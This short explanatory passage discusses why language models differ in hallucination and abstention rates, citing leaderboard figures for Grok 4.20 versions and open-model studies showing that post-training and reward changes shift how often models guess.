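These rankings don't show why a model declines to answer, and developers of leading models don't publish enough to settle the question. Google could have achieved Carbon's low hallucination rate with refusal examples, a penalty for errors, more carefully chosen training text, or a filter that checks each answer before the user sees it.

In the April rankings, Grok 4.20 had a hallucination rate of 22%, while another version with the same number and date stamp had a rate of 17%. The two probably shared their pre-training, in which case the difference came from a later change, which could have been new examples, a new reward or just different instructions.

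Open models allow better comparisons. The copies of Tülu 3 shared a base model but abstained more or less often depending on their later training. Terven and colleagues changed the reward while keeping the rest of the training largely the same, which greatly changed how much the models guessed. Both results show that how much a model guesses can change greatly while its pre-training text stays the same.
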